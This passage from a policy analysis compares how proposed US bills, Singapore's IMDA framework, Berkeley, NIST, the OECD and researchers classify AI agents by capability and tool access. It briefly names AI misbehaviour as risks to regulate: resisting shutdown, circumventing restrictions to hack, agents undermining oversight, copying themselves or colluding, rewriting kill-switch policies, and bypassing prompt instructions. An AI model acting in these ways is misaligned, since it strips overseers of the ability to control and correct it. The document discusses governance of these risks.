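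But a state couldn't make B's developer disclose its catastrophic-risk tests to that firm, because the bill would reserve this subject for the federal government, along with outside audits and incident reporting.

The part on incident reporting may go further than its sponsors intended. It is headed "Frontier AI", but its text refers to incidents involving "an AI model", with no minimum compute. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring A's developer to report that criminals were using its model, even though the federal bill wouldn't require a report either. A court might limit the text to frontier models because of the heading, but it would be safer for Congress to write that limit into the text.

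### A ban on superintelligent systems

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to its one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

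The sponsors' summary doesn't mention training compute. The first definition depends on general competence, and because it refers to systems, it covers any abilities the tools add. A developer couldn't avoid the ban by selling its model without a browser, since a customer can connect one in minutes.

But the words "easily be modified" may cover far too much. If B matched humans at most kinds of work, A could do so too by calling B. The same problem arises with Sharkey and colleagues' absolute capabilities, but here the penalty is up to 20 years in prison. Regulators would have to decide that using another model's abilities doesn't count as modifying a system, or treat every model that can competently call another as a potential superintelligence.

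The bill also bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," according to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. These are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

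A narrow system can display one of these traits. A program that could only break into computers might qualify, so the distinction between narrow and general AI matters much less for this part of the bill. Tools matter more, because a model in a chat window can explain how an attack works but can't carry one out without access to a network. The same model might therefore be legal for one customer and illegal for another who had connected it to a terminal.

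That also makes this the only one of the federal bills with a published text that could clearly apply to the second firm in case A. The firm possesses and deploys a system, and it doesn't matter that another company trained the model. An agent that reads and pays invoices probably has none of the banned traits, though its code interpreter might raise questions. The system in case C almost certainly has none. The system in case B is more likely to have one, particularly if its code interpreter can access the internet.

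### Whether the ban covers today's AI

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems people already use. He cites the sponsors' press release, in which they say that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as banned traits. He adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that the bill does not define "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI.

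The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem, because it includes systems that only match human abilities, which is closer to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his plan. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, in which case the bill would ban a model that was already on sale.

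The bill's sponsors don't think today's most advanced systems are acceptable as they are, so the bill is at least partly meant to cover them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI*, reports that the bill would pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Such systems would then need approval before release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, including unauthorised hacking and resisting shutdown, which suggests that a developer could make some banned systems legal again.

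This answers the complaint that the ban is accidental, but not the complaint that it is vague. A company needs to know whether its coding agent "greatly" accelerates AI research before it risks prison. The need is more urgent for a firm that only connects the agent to its own software, because it has fewer people who could find out. Removing an ability from a model is also much harder than disconnecting a tool. For some of the traits, a rule against certain combinations of model and access would be easier to follow than a ban on every system that displays them.

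### Where the proposals stand

No federal bill described here has become law. Cappelletti thought the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Senate leaders have been working on a third approach. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

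As of mid-September, the senators had published no text. Cruz said his committee might hold a session to amend and vote on a bill, but he had cancelled one in the summer to focus on child safety. The negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

The Senate draft would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as US companies that have them. That could be a much smaller group than the House bill covers. B is above 10^26 operations, but it might not count as one of the most advanced models if dozens of newer ones are better. A would again not be covered. The duty to design safe "products" might extend to a developer's own agents and their tools, but this depends on wording that nobody outside the talks has seen.

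Casar now also wants a narrower bill for the next Congress. In November he told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority and might attract Republicans, according to Reason. Such a bill would still have to define what it bans. A model can't do much AI research without access to code, data and many chips, so one option would be to regulate that access inside the companies. Lawmakers would then need to know which models a developer had connected to its own training systems, which they couldn't learn from training compute alone.

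## How system-level risk frameworks classify agents

Some guidance on agents starts with what an agent can access. Most of it was published in 2026 by a government agency, a university centre and standards bodies. None of it is law, but it shows how regulators could classify agents without counting training operations. Singapore's guidance includes examples from companies that have tried this approach.

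### Singapore's risk factors

The fullest example is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Following it is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

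The organisation assesses each proposed use itself, by asking how bad a failure would be and how likely one is:

- A failure is worse if the field tolerates few errors, if the agent has access to sensitive data or outside systems, if it can change things instead of only reading them, if it can take many kinds of action, or if nobody can easily undo what it does.
- A failure is likelier if the agent plans its own work, if the task is complex, if the agent reads untrusted material from outside, if another company runs it and reveals little about it, or if several agents interact.

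The list, which IMDA doesn't claim is complete, includes neither training compute nor the range of tasks the model can perform. The organisation assesses competence later, by testing whether the agent finishes its tasks, follows company policy and calls the right tools with the right inputs.

In case A, the second firm would do the assessment. Its agent handles money, can change outside systems and reads email from strangers, so it does badly on most of the factors. IMDA also gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that should wait for a person's approval. The payment account didn't affect the agent's class under the EU AI Act, but under IMDA's framework, disconnecting it lowers the risk and removes the need for that approval. The risk still isn't low, because the agent can write to outside parties, which IMDA also considers hard to reverse, and can do almost anything in a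 browser that an employee could.

B would get nearly the same assessment as A, since the factors mostly concern tools, tasks and data. That is reasonable for accidents, where the more competent model may even be safer. It is less reasonable for misuse, because a criminal could do more with B and would skip the risk assessment for both.

The framework also handles case C well. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data moves through a system. The map would show a stranger's voice message passing through the transcription model to an agent that can pay people, which classifying C as a narrow model would not reveal.

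The assessment leads mainly to limits on the agent. An organisation should give it only the tools it needs, and should block forbidden tools in software instead of instructing the model not to use them. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, has a payroll agent that works this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the agreed limits. The ceiling holds however capable the model is, though a forged expense claim that stays under it could presumably still get through.

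### Berkeley, NIST and the OECD

Much of the American guidance builds on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards body. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that make or use AI, which do their own assessments. According to Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk*, organisations following the part called Measure should choose suitable ways to measure their risks and document any they can't measure.

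In February 2026 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, extended this framework to agents with its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile is based on the view that model-centred approaches can't adequately deal with systems that make their own decisions. It recommends controls for risks such as agents undermining human oversight, copying themselves, colluding, or passing false information along a chain of other agents, but the university can't require anyone to adopt them.

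Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that the profile still rests on the model-centred structure it was supposed to replace, and that its controls assume the problem they are meant to address won't arise. As the title suggests, a kill switch is of little use if the agent can rewrite the rules for using it. If the objection is right, a framework written for agents may still focus on the model rather than the whole system.

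In the same month, NIST launched a standards initiative for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the aims are agents that people adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users, and that work with one another. The initiative has three parts, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026): industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. None of them classifies agents by risk. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) thinks the resulting standards could influence procurement requirements and supervision, so a bank might find them hard to ignore even if they stayed voluntary.

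*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper also published in February, is mostly about terminology. It compares the features that existing definitions of agents mention most often and relates them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. It contains no assessments for companies to carry out and imposes no duties on them. But regulators often borrow the OECD's definitions, so the paper may affect which products later rules cover.

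### Generality as one scale among four

A more exact way of describing agents comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Atoosa Kasirzadeh works at Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind. They rate an agent from 0 to 5 on four scales:

- Autonomy runs from a system that can act only as a person dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. They adapted this scale from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.
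- Efficacy is how far the agent can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters to people.
- Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through pursuing one simple goal directly, to breaking goals into many competing parts and finally generating new goals.
- Generality runs from no useful ability, through mastery of a single game, to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

Efficacy is the scale closest to reach, and it depends on two judgements:

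| Impact on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In a mediated environment, people carry out what the agent proposes, while in a physical one the agent handles objects itself. A bank transfer fits neither description very well, since no person carries it out and no object moves. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a 3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could control a browser and call other software, and agents A and B can reasonably get the same score.

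The first four rows below are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings. The others apply their definitions to cases A and B, assuming a person has to approve unusual payments.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
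| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Case A, four tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Case A, payment service removed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Case B, four tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Case B, payment service removed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's car as less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but higher on every other dimension of their framework. A law that used generality as its dividing line would therefore be stricter with the chatbot, although only the car can hit a pedestrian. They instead use generality to help judge whether rules for a single sector are enough, because a specialised agent can be dangerous within its field, while a general one can cause problems in many fields at once.

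A and B have the same efficacy and differ by one level in both goal complexity and generality. That seems right for two agents with equal reach and unequal competence, though another person could easily score some of these a level higher or lower.

Removing the payment service does not change the classification, because each agent still has a browser, an email account and a code interpreter, which are enough for an intermediate impact. If the firm removed all four tools, A would drop to about the level of ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy and efficacy. The scale therefore distinguishes an agent that acts from a chatbot that writes, but it is too coarse to reflect the addition of a single tool. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy table as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale or reversibility could be added to it. With reversibility added, the payment service would probably affect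 the rating.

The profile also doesn't combine its four scores into a total. A legislature would have to decide whether a 4 for autonomy is worse than a 4 for generality, or set a separate duty for each scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel lean towards separate duties, such as closer monitoring for autonomous agents and stronger safety measures for those with high efficacy.

### Companies that classify their own agents

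Since Singapore's framework has no official tiers, companies have made their own. IMDA describes how the automation company Dayos scored every type of internal IT request on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample later. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The drug company MSD has five levels, based on factors such as permissions, data and human oversight.

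These schemes are sensible, but they depend on judgements that are easy to dispute. Dayos puts password resets in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. If an impostor requests the reset, the company can change the password again but can't get back any files the impostor has copied in the meantime. Dayos may well have other protections against impostors. Even so, two careful companies could put the same request in different tiers, and a careless one has a reason to choose the lower tier, because human review costs money.

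IMDA also leaves the organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. This works well enough when the organisation would bear the losses itself. But if the agent handles customers' money or writes to strangers, much of the risk falls on people who had no say in the decision.

### What developers disclose

An outsider checking a company's classification would often find little information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each in documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, but didn't test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the results and received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

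Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries these items produced across 30 agents. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are reports on a product's risks and test results. Platforms on which businesses build agents did worst, with about two thirds of their safety entries empty.

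An empty entry means only that the researchers found no public information about testing, and the developer may still have tested. The Index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. But a regulator couldn't classify these 30 products by their safeguards from public documents, and would need the power to demand more information.

Nearly all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This supports the case for model-based rules, because testers can concentrate on a handful of models. Staufer and colleagues accept this, but warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. For example, HubSpot sells a platform on which businesses build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with those agents, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model.

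### Counting tools

Tools are easier to observe than safety tests because developers publish many of them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public tools for the UK AI Security Institute. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to tools, in which a small program called a server provides an agent with one or more tools. Stein searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery for servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, then used a language model to discard false matches and classify the tools on the remaining 19,388 servers.

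Over those 16 months, tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser, made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. Most tools were for software development, and few of the tools that change something were for high-stakes occupations, with finance as the main exception.

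Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and someone can download a server without an agent ever calling it. The figures also leave out private tools and many that companies host online. They probably reflect what developers are trying out more than what businesses use every day.

The study also shows how reliably people can apply such categories, because Stein had human experts check samples of the labels. They agreed with the language model 81% of the time on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts, and 72% on whether it is narrow or general. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.7 for the first question and only 0.3 for the second. The two checks aren't strictly comparable, because 14 people labelled individual tools for the first and six labelled whole servers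 for the second. Still, people seem to find it easier to agree on what a tool does than on how general it is. A law that divided tools into narrow and general ones would create borderline cases like those that already arise under the law on models.

Yet the difference between narrow and general tools matters for oversight. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear uses and risks, whereas a browser can download a file the user needs or malware. For the same reason, removing the payment service from A may not stop it from making payments. If the browser is still logged in to the firm's bank, the agent may be able to pay people through the bank's website. An inspector with a list of A's tools would see that the payment service had gone and might wrongly conclude that A could no longer make payments.

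Public lists may also become less informative. By February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped write them, up from 6% in January 2025. Stein expects this kind of monitoring to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

### Permissions that change during the day

Even an accurate classification can be out of date within hours. IMDA describes how CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files without asking the user. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can become permanent for a project. Users can also loosen or tighten the default settings for each project. The same product could therefore belong in several risk classes on the same day, depending on who is using it.

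IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes to an agent require a review. Rewording an instruction might need only a quick check, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one. Changes to tools can also trigger a review. This is practical for a company with a few dozen agents and someone in charge of them, but less so for a five-person firm where the person who connects the payment service would also be the reviewer. A regulator could instead classify each agent by the most it could ever do, which would be simple but would put nearly every agent that accepts new tools in the top class.

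Rules about particular actions avoid much of the problem because nobody has to classify the agent first. For example, a rule that a person must approve every transfer to a new account applies no matter when the agent got its access. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt, so the software has to enforce the rule. Someone also has to list the dangerous actions, which is easy for payments and much harder for a code interpreter.

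Approval becomes less effective when reviewers stop paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds provides little oversight, whatever the agent's official level of autonomy.

### How rules for other products cope

Supporters of system-level rules can reply that regulators don't inspect every car or toaster either. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect appears later. How strict the rules are depends on the product and its use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a similar approach for agents, in which a self-driving car must meet road safety requirements and a classroom assistant needs protections for children. The EU's list of high-risk uses also ties requirements to what a system is used for.

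This answers the complaint that there are too many systems well, but only partly answers the complaint that firms classify themselves. A carmaker that certifies its own cars has to meet a standard somebody else wrote, and can face penalties and an expensive recall if the cars don't meet it. Companies that follow Singapore's framework write their own tiers, and the framework itself has no penalties. Both could change under a system-level approach, and NIST's work may eventually supply some of the missing standards.

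The comparison works less well for general agents. A toaster's manufacturer knows what it is for, but an agent's buyer can give it access to a bank account in minutes and may use it for something the seller never had in mind. Duties after sale also depend on finding the product. A carmaker can usually trace the owners of a faulty car, but nobody keeps a list of the firms that have downloaded a model and connected it to their bank accounts. If officials found a dangerous fault in A's model, they could publish a warning but wouldn't know which firms to contact.
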